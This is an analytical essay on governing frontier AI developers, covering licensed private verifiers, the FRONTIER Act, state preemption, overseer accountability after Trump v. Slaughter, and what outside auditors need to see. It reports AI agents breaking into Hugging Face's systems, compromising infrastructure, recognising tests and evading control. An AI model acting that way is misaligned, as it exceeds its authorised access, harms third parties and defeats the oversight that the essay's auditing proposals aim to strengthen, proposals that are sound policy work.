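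Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary scheme for developers. Private bodies authorised and overseen by the government would certify that a developer had met a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect the developer from tort claims (civil suits for damages) over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball wants several such bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. He argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and he also objects to one on political and economic grounds.

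This bargain appeals to legislators who can't agree on a mandate. But the developer that most needs inspection can stay out, and is more likely to if it thinks courts would rarely hold it liable anyway. A developer that fears lawsuits has more reason to join, but then the people its customers harm lose a way to get compensation. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much safer certification makes the models, and there is no record yet to judge by.

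Ball would certify companies rather than individual models because developers already adjust their models almost weekly. Kalkar and colleagues instead want each finding to apply to a defined version and use of a system, and they warn against extending it to the developer or its brand. Certifying the company can hide a bad product, but a certificate for one version can be out of date within days. A verifier could examine the company's safety process continuously and also test each important version, though doing both would cost more than doing either alone.

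Several states have begun to build parts of such a market. Under SB 813, which California passed in September 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency designates IVOs that can demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. IVOs need this designation, a form of licence, by 2028. Developers do not have to hire an IVO, though some might do so to reassure customers. Connecticut's pilot, which became law in May, allows the state to select up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against state standards. Illinois requires audits but does not license the auditors. As Kalkar and colleagues describe the law, it asks only that qualified professionals carry out the audits.

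### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would combine the duty and the licence. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9925. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods, including how it would keep them up to date. Expert panels could advise on whether to grant or revoke a licence.

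The requirement to hire an IVO would apply only to developers that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The IVO would have a right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, it would have to report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so that managers could not soften any criticism before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it would do about the recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether that was enough.

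Large developers below that size would need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The IVO has the harder task of judging whether the framework is good enough. Very large developers would undergo both checks.

The bill's standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material chance of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Only certain causes count, such as help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The legislature thus decides which disasters matter, but a private firm would weigh a model's benefits against the chance of one, using methods it had proposed. Even though the Under Secretary would have to approve those methods, this is a large political judgement to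 leave to a contractor.

A model that sometimes breaks into other people's computers might not meet this definition if the likely damage is well below $1 billion. If the IVO thought the model did meet it, and had earlier found the company's precautions adequate, it would have to send a supplemental report within seven days of changing its mind. The developer's formal response would reach the Under Secretary up to 21 days later. The process could therefore take 28 days, nearly the extra month that a safety team might want to finish a safeguard, and the developer could release the model in the meantime. Only the Secretary of Commerce could order the developer to wait, and only if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

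Setting up the system would also take time. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the first suitable one getting its licence. If everyone used all the time allowed, compulsory assessments would begin more than 18 months after the bill became law.

### Who may add to the federal rules?

In exchange for these duties, the July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Legislators call this preemption. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. States would keep general laws that do not single out AI developers, rules for companies that use AI, and protections for children.

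Illinois would probably lose its compulsory audits, but California's SB 813 might survive, since it puts no duty on developers. The ban would also protect any company that builds an AI model, while the federal duties that replace the state laws apply only to developers that train models above a threshold of computing power. A state therefore could not require a safety report on catastrophic risk from a developer just under the threshold, even though federal law would require nothing from that developer.

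The June draft would have let both the audits and the limits on states expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The July version of the preemption clause has no expiry date, which makes it more valuable to companies that want one national rule, and more dangerous if federal oversight turns out to be weak. State attorneys general could still request the IVOs' reports and sue developers for breaching the federal rules.

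In November Trahan released a summary of a rewritten bill that would make the federal rules a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but not stronger ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) asks who would decide whether a state law is more protective. This could be difficult to judge if, for example, a state audited many more companies than the federal government but audited each of them half as often.

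The bill's future is uncertain. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, and by September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further step. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November. The Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes. Those changes include broader incident reporting and mandatory audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. If the present Congress does not pass the bill before it ends in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They would then need a Republican president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

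### Shopping for a lenient verifier

In a market of competing verifiers, developers may hire whichever firm asks the least of them. A strict verifier would then lose clients, which would discourage the others from being strict. The small number of developers would make this pressure worse. If three verifiers shared five very large clients, losing one could easily cost a firm half its income from this work.

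Supporters of licensing reply that the government can revoke the licence of a verifier that gets things wrong. Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs and where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, makes this argument for the FRONTIER Act. It praises the bill for setting one public standard and letting verifiers compete over how to check that developers meet it. Verifiers cannot lower the standard, so they are supposed to compete on the quality and cost of their methods. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, likes licensing verifiers because it is more flexible than fixing technical standards in law.

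The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified fail to meet the standard. The IVO can keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the models failed because the developer did not carry out that remedy. This gives verifiers a good reason to record weaknesses in writing. It may also tempt them to list every weakness they can imagine, but a list without adequate remedies would not save the licence.

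Under the bill, officials can revoke an IVO's licence when a model's precautions are inadequate, even if nobody has been hurt. Revocation would be a weak threat if they had to wait for a catastrophe, because a careless IVO might collect fees for ten years before one of its clients had an accident. Officials can also demand an extra assessment at any time to see whether another IVO reaches the same result. If the second IVO repeatedly finds problems that the first one missed, the government has evidence of leniency before there is any harm.

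But somebody in government has to notice that a result looks wrong and decide which verifier is right, which takes some of the same technical expertise that private verifiers were supposed to provide. The June draft would have put CAISI in charge of oversight and given it $300 million over three years. The July bill gives the job to the new Under Secretary and sets no budget for it, apart from fees to cover registering developers. Congress could provide the money in another law. Without that money, the Under Secretary might have to judge the verifiers by their own reports.

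There may also be so few verifiers that punishing one is impractical. If only two or three firms can do the work, revoking one firm's licence leaves several developers without a legal verifier and gives the remaining firms more power. The bill asks the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number and independence of IVOs, but these reports would reveal a shortage without fixing it.

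The bill sets fines for developers that obstruct verification but none for careless verifiers. It also protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except when a victim can prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without this protection, small testing firms might refuse the work, because they could never pay for a billion-dollar disaster. But with it, losing the licence is almost the only penalty a lenient verifier faces.

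A legislature could also give developers a reason to choose careful verifiers. Under a scheme like Ball's, a developer could lose its legal protection if its verifier lost its licence. Another remedy is to stop developers from choosing their own verifiers, which would remove much of the pressure on verifiers to be lenient.

### Expertise, speed, conflicts and control

A government agency, an industry body and a private firm would all compete for the same small group of experts. An industry body could borrow engineers from its members, and a private firm could offer higher salaries than a government agency. Government officials, however, have access to secret intelligence about threats that the others would struggle to get. All three would face problems of measurement. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult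 to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

Private bodies can probably change their methods faster than a government agency. A verifier can add a test as soon as someone discovers a new danger, though it may need approval for a large change to its plan. An agency may need months to change a rule. But when a model is about to be released, officials with discretion can act fastest, because an industry body has to follow procedures that its members accepted and a verifier has to persuade the developer or the government.

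| | Government supervision | Industry body | Licensed verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the standard | Legislature in outline, officials in detail | The body, with an agency's approval | Government in outline, verifiers in detail |
| Inspects | Officials | The body's staff | A private firm that the developer hires |
| Decides | Officials | The body, subject to appeal | Government, using the verifier's report |
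| Can remove the overseer | Ministers or legislators | The supervising agency | The licensing agency |
| Expertise | Hard to hire; has secret intelligence | Close to the developers' engineers | Can pay well and specialise |
| Speed | Slow to write rules, quick to intervene | Quick if members agree | Quick to change tests, slow to force action |
| Conflicts of interest | Long contact with the company; political pressure | Members pay for it and help to run it | A strict firm may lose clients |
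| Public control | Most direct | Through the supervising agency | Only as good as the agency's own checks |

### Combining them

The weaknesses in the table differ enough that a combination looks better than any one model. Government could set the standard, and only government could stop a release. Licensed verifiers could do most of the detailed testing, and the industry could pay for shared tools so that verifiers' results were comparable. A team of supervisors for each developer would read the verifiers' reports, talk to the company regularly and repeat some of the tests. It could be much smaller than the teams that supervise banks, because it wouldn't have to do all the inspecting itself.

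Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which respondents rated such mixtures at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms. The survey measured only opinion, and no country has yet tried the full combination on frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close, with its public standard, private verifiers and power to issue emergency orders. But it lacks a permanent group of officials who know each company well, and it gives officials few ways to act on a problem that is serious but not yet an emergency.

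Combining overseers has its own risks. A verifier may pass a doubtful result, expecting supervisors to check it, and the supervisors may assume the verifier already has. The law could reduce this risk by making one named body responsible for each decision. Developers could also face several requests for the same records, unless the overseers agreed to share them.

A government that can't build everything at once should probably start with its own technical staff. They could run a few voluntary tests and learn how developers work before they had to judge private verifiers. If the government licensed verifiers first, it would have to choose among them knowing little about the work, and might discover only later that it had licensed the wrong ones.

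## Whom should the overseer itself answer to?

If only government can stop a release, legislators have to delegate that decision to officials, because few legislators can interpret a safety test. Political scientists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal (the legislature) gives a task to an agent (the overseer) that knows more about the task and may want something different. The overseer's officials might want to avoid conflict or to work for a developer later, or they might want far less AI than voters do.

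The legislature cannot easily see how carefully the overseer works, and it can't be sure what sort of person it has appointed. Cameron and Gordon (2021) explain in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* how theorists have modelled the same difficulty between voters and politicians. Early models treated all politicians as alike and relied on the threat of losing office to make them work. Most later models assume that politicians differ in skill or in what they want, so voters study past conduct mainly to decide whom to keep. For an AI overseer, appointing the wrong person may be the more serious problem, since the threat of dismissal can't help a director who does not understand the tests.

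Scholars disagree about how much control legislators lose when they delegate power. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) reports that some assume expert officials will systematically mislead legislators, so that delegating power amounts to giving it up. Others think oversight can prevent this. The pessimistic view is more plausible than usual for AI, because the developer knows more than the overseer, and the overseer knows more than the legislature.

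### The tools of control

A legislature can start by writing a detailed mandate. Hall and Miler (2008) cite research on how legislators use specific statutes to limit an agency's discretion when they doubt it will stay loyal. Detailed mandates work badly for frontier AI because a list of required tests soon goes out of date. A vague duty to prevent catastrophes lasts longer but leaves the overseer to decide how much risk the public should bear. In the United States, a vague mandate also makes lawsuits more likely, since the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

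Elected politicians can appoint an overseer who shares their aims, but they have to choose before seeing that person do the job, and most people who understand frontier models have worked for developers. If the choice turns out badly, politicians can remove the official. The possibility of removal also affects decisions when nobody is removed. For example, if a director is about to delay a model for a month because its safeguard isn't ready, and the developer's chief executive calls the president, the director has to consider whether she could lose her job.

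Cutting an overseer's budget attracts less attention than dismissing its leaders. If a legislature reduces the overseer's staff from 100 to 20, the overseer keeps all its duties but will inspect much less. Fees from developers or a budget fixed for several years would protect the overseer, but would also take away the legislature's simplest way to show that it is unhappy.

Requiring the overseer to give reasons interferes less with its judgement. It has to explain its decision in public and answer objections, so outsiders can check whether the decision fits the evidence. But some evidence about an AI model is too dangerous to publish, and publicity can distort decisions. Cameron and Gordon describe models of pandering in which a politician may do something popular that she knows to be wrong if voters see the action at once but its results only much later. Similarly, an overseer could get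 immediate credit for blocking an unpopular company's AI model, even if nobody ever learns whether it was dangerous.

Courts can overturn a decision that breaks the law or ignores the evidence. Judges are independent of the overseer and its political superiors, but they may not know whether a safety test is any good, and a lawsuit can easily outlast the delay it challenges. Developers can also sue much more easily than the public can. A refusal costs a developer sales, whereas a member of the public who fears a lenient approval will struggle to show the personal injury that US federal courts require.

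Finally, a law can expire unless the legislature renews it, as the June draft of the FRONTIER Act would have done. Legislators then have to reconsider whether the arrangement works. But opponents of oversight only have to block the renewal, which is easier than passing a repeal. In the year before the law was due to expire, the overseer would also find it hard to recruit, and a developer under investigation could wait for the law to lapse.

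### Patrols and alarms

Legislators can use these tools sensibly only if they know what the overseer is doing. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguish "police patrols", in which legislators examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, from "fire alarms", in which they set up procedures for outsiders to complain, then act when somebody does. McCubbins and Schwartz defended Congress against the charge that it neglected oversight, arguing that it had reasonably chosen fire alarms, which take less of its own effort because other people do the watching. An agency that expects complaints may also behave better. Congress patrols too, and MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that its committees spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies.

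If a committee has time to examine 10 of an overseer's 200 decisions in a year and picks them at random, a bad decision has a 5 per cent chance of being examined. Outsiders who care about a particular decision will look at it anyway, so relying on them saves the committee time.

Congress can rely on complaints to learn of the overseer's mistakes only if someone is harmed by a bad decision and knows it. Cameron and Gordon recount an argument by the economist Canice Prendergast that students complain when a teaching assistant gives them an unexpectedly low grade but not an unexpectedly high one, and that an agency's clients do the same. A developer would tell Congress within hours if the overseer held up its model for no good reason. If the overseer passed a model it should have stopped, the developer wouldn't complain and hardly anyone else would know. Congress would therefore mostly hear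 that oversight was too strict, and the overseer would learn to be lenient.

Campaign groups could complain to legislators when the overseer is too lenient. But if a group objects to every release, legislators may stop listening. Game theorists have found the same problem with judges who dissent too often to attract a higher court's attention. Complaints also need evidence that is easy to check. In Cameron and Gordon's model of elections, a challenger's accusations inform voters only if voters can check them very easily. A person who says that an unreleased model is dangerous can rarely offer such evidence without revealing trade secrets. Even well-founded complaints may get no answer. Bellodi, in *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy*, studied 13 million public comments on proposed rules and found that members of Congress respond selectively.

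An AI overseer therefore needs more routine checking than McCubbins and Schwartz's argument would suggest. The legislature's auditors could re-examine a random sample of its approvals every year, including ones that nobody had questioned. They would need technical training and security clearances. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which, according to Lau and colleagues, will help assess why AI systems malfunction. That prepares members to respond to reported problems, but someone still has to do the routine checks.

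Congress would also have to decide which of its members should oversee the body. Every committee would like someone else to do the tedious inspecting, but none wants to lose jurisdiction. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House in January, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI. Lau and colleagues relay a report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against the idea to protect their jurisdictions.

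### Too close and too loose

The US AI Safety Institute is the usual example of an overseer that politicians controlled too closely. The Biden administration set it up in late 2023 inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, with about $10 million and no statute of its own. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it CAISI. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, says that the old institute was underfunded, that the government replaced its safety mission with deregulation, and that the Commerce Secretary publicly described the earlier mission as "censorship". He thinks something similar happened to the UK AI Safety Institute when it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

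He overstates the damage. Both institutes still test frontier models, and the British one had a budget of £100 million. A newly elected government is also entitled to change an agency's priorities, and many of Trump's voters presumably wanted less regulation. But the administration changed the mission worryingly easily. It did not need a vote in Congress, and courts had little to review. A later Commerce Secretary could change the mission again just as quickly, so developers have little reason to build their plans around it.

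Wallsten offers RAND, which shaped American nuclear strategy after the Second World War, as an example of the opposite failure. He admires its work and wants a similar institution for AI, but concedes that it had enormous influence without democratic oversight. He also cites a history that traces disastrous misjudgements in Vietnam to RAND's assumption that people behave rationally. RAND only gave advice. An AI overseer with as much freedom and the power to stop releases would be deciding how much danger a country should accept in return for faster medical research or a lead over China, and voters would have no way to change its policy.

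Wallsten would protect his proposed institution with an endowment that its funders could not take back. That is reasonable for about fourteen scholars who study incentives and institutions, but an agency that gives orders should be easier to hold accountable. Even his scholars would not be free of political influence. He cites research finding that politicians influence an agency most when they create it, through its mandate, board and appointment rules, so an overseer that seems independent may still be following the wishes of people who left office years ago.

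### The audit regulator created after Enron

Congress tried to avoid both failures when it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets. The energy company Enron had collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved misleading accounts. The accounting profession had largely policed itself until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave that job to the PCAOB. The board has five full-time members who serve staggered five-year terms, and only two of them may be accountants.

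The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them. It is legally a private nonprofit corporation, so it can pay its staff more than a government agency could. It is funded by fees on listed companies and brokers, so it doesn't depend on Congress for annual funding. But the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members, approves its rules and budget, and hears appeals against its penalties.

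Congress had also protected the members from the SEC, which could remove them only for good cause, such as abusing their authority. After the board criticised its audits, a small Nevada accounting firm, Beckstead and Watts, challenged this protection in court together with the Free Enterprise Fund, a group that campaigns for less regulation. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled in their favour on this point by five votes to four. According to SCOTUSblog's *Free Enterprise Fund and Beckstead and Watts, LLP v. Public Company Accounting*, the Court reasoned that the president had too little control over people who enforced federal law, because he could remove SEC commissioners only for good cause and they could remove board members only for good cause. Law & Liberty's *The Mistake of Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* points out that the statute creating the SEC never gave its commissioners this protection,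 which the Court assumed they had because both sides assumed so.

The Court struck out only the board members' protection against removal and left the rest of the Act in force (Hamilton, 2010). The board kept its inspectors, standards and fees, but the SEC could now dismiss its members at will. This gave the SEC's commissioners more power, according to Crowell & Moring's *Sarbanes-Oxley Survives but Supreme Court Bolsters Discretion to Remove PCAOB Members*.

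In 2021, soon after Democrats took control of the SEC, it dismissed William Duhnke, the chairman of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The SEC had appointed Duhnke in 2017, when it replaced all five board members under its chairman at the time, Jay Clayton, who now leads the Super Intelligence Force. The PCAOB is still a good precedent for having experts inspect and a public agency correct them, but a poor one for protecting those experts from a change of government.

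### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

In June 2026 the Supreme Court weakened the protection of agencies like the SEC from presidential control. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and by law the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court ruled 6–3 that the limit on removal was unconstitutional, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed it.

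A fixed term therefore no longer protects an FTC commissioner from being removed early by the president. The Court ruled only on the FTC, but Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of other commissions at will too. The ruling covers agencies with executive power, which includes making binding rules for private parties, deciding cases against them and suing them in federal court. A federal AI commission that could fine a developer or hold back a model would almost certainly be covered.

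The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is an exception. The Congressional Research Service says the Court upheld the Fed governors' protection from removal on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, because of the bank's distinct history. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humphrey’s Executor* (2026) treats the question as unsettled. Either way, a new AI agency could not claim a comparable history.

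The Court also left room for Congress to protect leaders from dismissal if their agency exercises no executive power. An institute that only tested models and published the results might qualify, though the Court did not say exactly where the boundary lies. If so, Congress could protect the institute's leaders from dismissal or give them power to act on their findings, but probably not both. States have more freedom, because the ruling rests on the president's powers and does not apply to state officials.

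The ruling also affects the PCAOB. The National Law Review notes that Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent lists the SEC among the agencies whose protection from removal is now in doubt. If a president wanted to remove a PCAOB member and the SEC's commissioners refused, he could probably replace the commissioners.

Chief Justice John Roberts defended the ruling in terms close to Bovens's chain of delegation. Officials answer to the president and the president answers to the voters, so an official whom the president cannot remove breaks the chain. The majority also argued that agencies free of presidential control often just become more subservient to Congress. The argument about voters is least convincing for narrow technical decisions. Voters choose a president on many issues at once, and few would change their vote because the president fired a director over one AI model. Sotomayor objected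 that the ruling unsettles more than a century of law and practice. She and Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, suggested that Congress might never have given agencies such broad powers if it had known their leaders would lose their protection from removal.

The Congressional Research Service lists what Congress can still do. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees, and Congress can take powers back from an agency, although Gorsuch expects that this would often need enough votes to override a veto. Congress can also set rules for how an agency makes decisions, such as requiring a quorum or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party.

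These voting rules would make it harder for a president to use a commission, but easier to paralyse it. If an AI commission needed four of its five members to act, a president who dismissed two could not get the other three to approve a favoured company's model, but those three also could not stop a dangerous one. When Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board fell below its quorum and could not decide cases for most of that year. A law creating an AI commission would therefore have to specify whether a release waits or goes ahead while the commission cannot vote.

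### The AI bodies and their superiors

Most public bodies that oversee AI developers, or may soon do so, never had the protection that FTC commissioners have lost. The table shows their formal position in December 2026.

| Body | Legal basis | Who appoints | Who removes | Who funds | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Decision of the US Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Congress, through NIST's budget | Commerce Secretary; Congress and its auditors |
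| UK AISI | Ministerial decision, within the science department | The department | The department | The department, from money voted by Parliament | Ministers; Parliament; National Audit Office |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision of 2024; AI Act | European Commission | European Commission | EU budget | EU courts; European Parliament; Court of Auditors |
| New York's AI office | RAISE Act, within the Department of Financial Services | The department, whose head the governor appoints with the state Senate's consent | The department; the governor can remove its head | The department, mainly from charges on firms it regulates | State courts; governor; legislature |
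| Super Intelligence Force | President Trump's announcement of 4 October 2026 | President | President | No separate budget announced | President and his chief of staff |

The European and New York offices have the firmest legal basis. The AI Act gives its enforcement powers to the Commission, so those powers would survive even if a new Commission renamed the European office or merged it with another. But the Commission also promotes European industry and negotiates trade with the United States, so it could be lenient for reasons unrelated to safety. Developers can challenge its fines in the EU's courts.

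New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI safety, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its office has no track record yet. *Trump v. Slaughter* does not affect the office, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would override much of the law the office is meant to apply.

UK AISI is in much the same position as CAISI. Ministers could change its mission or close it without a new law, and it has no power to make a developer hand over a model. It therefore depends on the goodwill of the government and the developers.

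The Super Intelligence Force depends entirely on President Trump. He announced it in a social media post that cites no law and mentions no money (Townhall, *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar*, 2026). He had signed an executive order five days earlier, but that order deals with terminology (STL.News, *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the force with three other officials, including FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent will also be members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

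Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that the administration is not presenting the force as a conventional regulator. The force will review how agencies learn about AI breaches and other failures, and recommend what role the federal government should play in oversight. But Trump has also told it to ensure that America keeps its lead in AI, and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". These aims conflict whenever a safeguard needs another month and a foreign rival is close behind. The president would then have to choose, and his announcement does not oblige him to explain his choice. Before *Trump v. Slaughter*, a member such as Ferguson could at least have disagreed with him without risking his seat on the FTC.

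### General policy and particular cases

An overseer should answer to elected politicians for its general policy. Politicians should decide how much risk is acceptable, choose the overseer's leaders and set its budget, preferably for several years at a time. They should have much less influence over whether a particular company may release a particular model, because they are most tempted to do favours in individual cases, and the public is least likely to notice such favours.

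Legislators could write this division into law. The overseer would have to publish its reasons for approving a release before the release went ahead, leaving out dangerous details. Any minister or president would have to put instructions to the overseer about a particular model in writing, and the overseer would send them to the legislature. The legislature's auditors would check a sample of approvals, and courts would hear challenges to lenient decisions as well as strict ones. The law could require a review of the overseer's powers every three years instead of setting an expiry date, and the powers would stay in force until legislators voted to change them.

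In the United States, the rule about instructions might not survive a legal challenge, because the president could argue that it interferes with his control of the executive branch. The duty to give reasons is safer, because the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's general procedural rules for agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. A president could still dismiss a director who refused to approve the model with the unfinished safeguard. Her successor could then approve it, but would have to explain publicly why the evidence was good enough.

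## What must outside assessors see, and what may they publish?

An official who must explain in public why a model is safe enough to release needs evidence, and the developer initially holds almost all of it. Outside assessors can check this evidence before the official relies on it, but only as much of it as the developer lets them see. What the public then learns depends on what the assessors may publish. Developers and assessors argued about both access and publication through the autumn of 2026.

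### Matching access to the claim

In September OpenAI published a document on what it wants outside assessors to do. OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model's safety that evidence can test (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A safety case combines several claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. It must also state the argument's uncertainties and any remaining risk.

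The developer whose model sometimes enters computer systems without permission might make several such claims. It might say that its new safeguard blocks these attempts, that nothing in training encouraged them, or that managers will hold the model back until the safeguard passes its tests. An assessor who could only test the model might refute the claim about the safeguard, but would learn little about what training encouraged and nothing about what the managers will do.

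Stephen Casper and colleagues argued more generally in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that assessors should be able to examine and modify a model's internal workings, and to see how the company built and tested it. Assessors with "black-box" access can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, so they can miss failures that their inputs don't trigger.

Anyone can test a public product, and one bad result disproves a claim that a released model never does something. Good results prove much less, even in large numbers, and they reveal little about how models behave inside the company. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the ordinary ChatGPT setup. An assessor who tested only ChatGPT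 could therefore have missed the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results, so reading what developers publish doesn't solve this problem.

An assessor with access to an unreleased model can find a danger before customers do. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, which let it send questions and receive answers while the model stayed on OpenAI's computers. METR could test the final version and a "railfree" one, and read raw chains of thought. Comparing a model with and without its guardrails helps to check claims about what the guardrails do. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire, but testing a model cannot confirm what a company writes about its own conduct. The assessor also needs a way to know that the model it tested is the one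 the company will release.

A model's internals are the numbers it learned in training and the signals that pass through it as it works. An assessor with access to them might look for signs that the model recognises when it is being tested, or retrain it slightly to see whether a hidden ability appears. This helps check claims that the model would behave as well in ordinary use as it did in testing. Researchers still understand these signals only partly, so finding nothing suspicious is weak evidence of safety.

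Training records show which behaviour earned the model a reward. If the model scored higher whenever it broke into a system to find an answer, the developer can hardly deny that training encouraged this. The records can't establish how the model will act in situations that training did not include, and the assessor may have to trust that the records are complete.

To check claims about the company's own conduct, an assessor needs internal documents and interviews. A memo can show when the safety team reported a flaw and who approved the release anyway, but orderly records don't prove that the model is safe. Staff can describe concerns that nobody dared to write down, or mention a log that the assessor didn't know to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees "help you find your blind spots". Employees can also be mistaken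 or hold a grudge, so an assessor would want a document or a test to support a serious allegation.

*Frontier AI Auditing* warns against "abstraction errors", such as concluding that a company is safe because one of its models passed a test. It therefore asks that auditors have access to governance records and information on how the company allocates its computing power. How much an auditor sees would depend on the audit's scope and how confident readers of the audit need to be.

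### Levels of assurance

An assessor who checked a company's records deserves more belief than one who reached the same conclusion by taking the records on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage of the research organisation AVERI and dozens of co-authors, sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference.

At AAL-1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. An auditor at AAL-4 could rule out any deception by the company that was large enough to matter. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the companies with the most advanced models.

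An auditor at AAL-1 might report that the unfinished safeguard blocked every attempt in the logs the developer supplied. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare those logs with other records and ask how managers decided which tests to run. The auditor would need AAL-4 to assure the public that the developer had not withheld a batch of failed tests.

These labels would make it harder for a company to present a short product test as a thorough inspection. A single level can still mislead when access is uneven. For example, an assessor might see every record of one training run but nothing about the decision to release the model. Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would benefit from wider access. That is a reason to read the recommendations carefully, but people who have done such assessments also know best what they couldn't see.

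A finding can soon go out of date. Under the paper's proposal, each finding would therefore state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. If the developer changed its safeguard a week after the audit, customers could no longer cite the audit as evidence that the safeguard worked.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Mother Jones reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit did the work. The other nonprofit was Redwood Research. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but according to Reuters they needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts of the agents' actions only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

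If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their report on a less complete record. OpenAI may simply have had trouble collecting the transcripts. But assessors usually can't tell from the records they have whether a gap is accidental or deliberate, and they may not notice it at all. This kind of dependence on the company separates AAL-1 from the higher levels.

The investigators also had far more material than three people could read. They acknowledged in their report that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they rated significantly below those of human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand, and often left out key details. More people and time would have helped with this, but more access would not have helped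 much.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes having an AI system read material that is too sensitive to share and give the auditors a summary or analysis. Greenblatt and his colleagues could open a transcript when an agent's summary looked odd, but auditors who could not see the original would have trouble catching the same mistakes. The paper also suggests letting a few members of the audit team read the material on-site under a strict confidentiality agreement, which avoids this problem.

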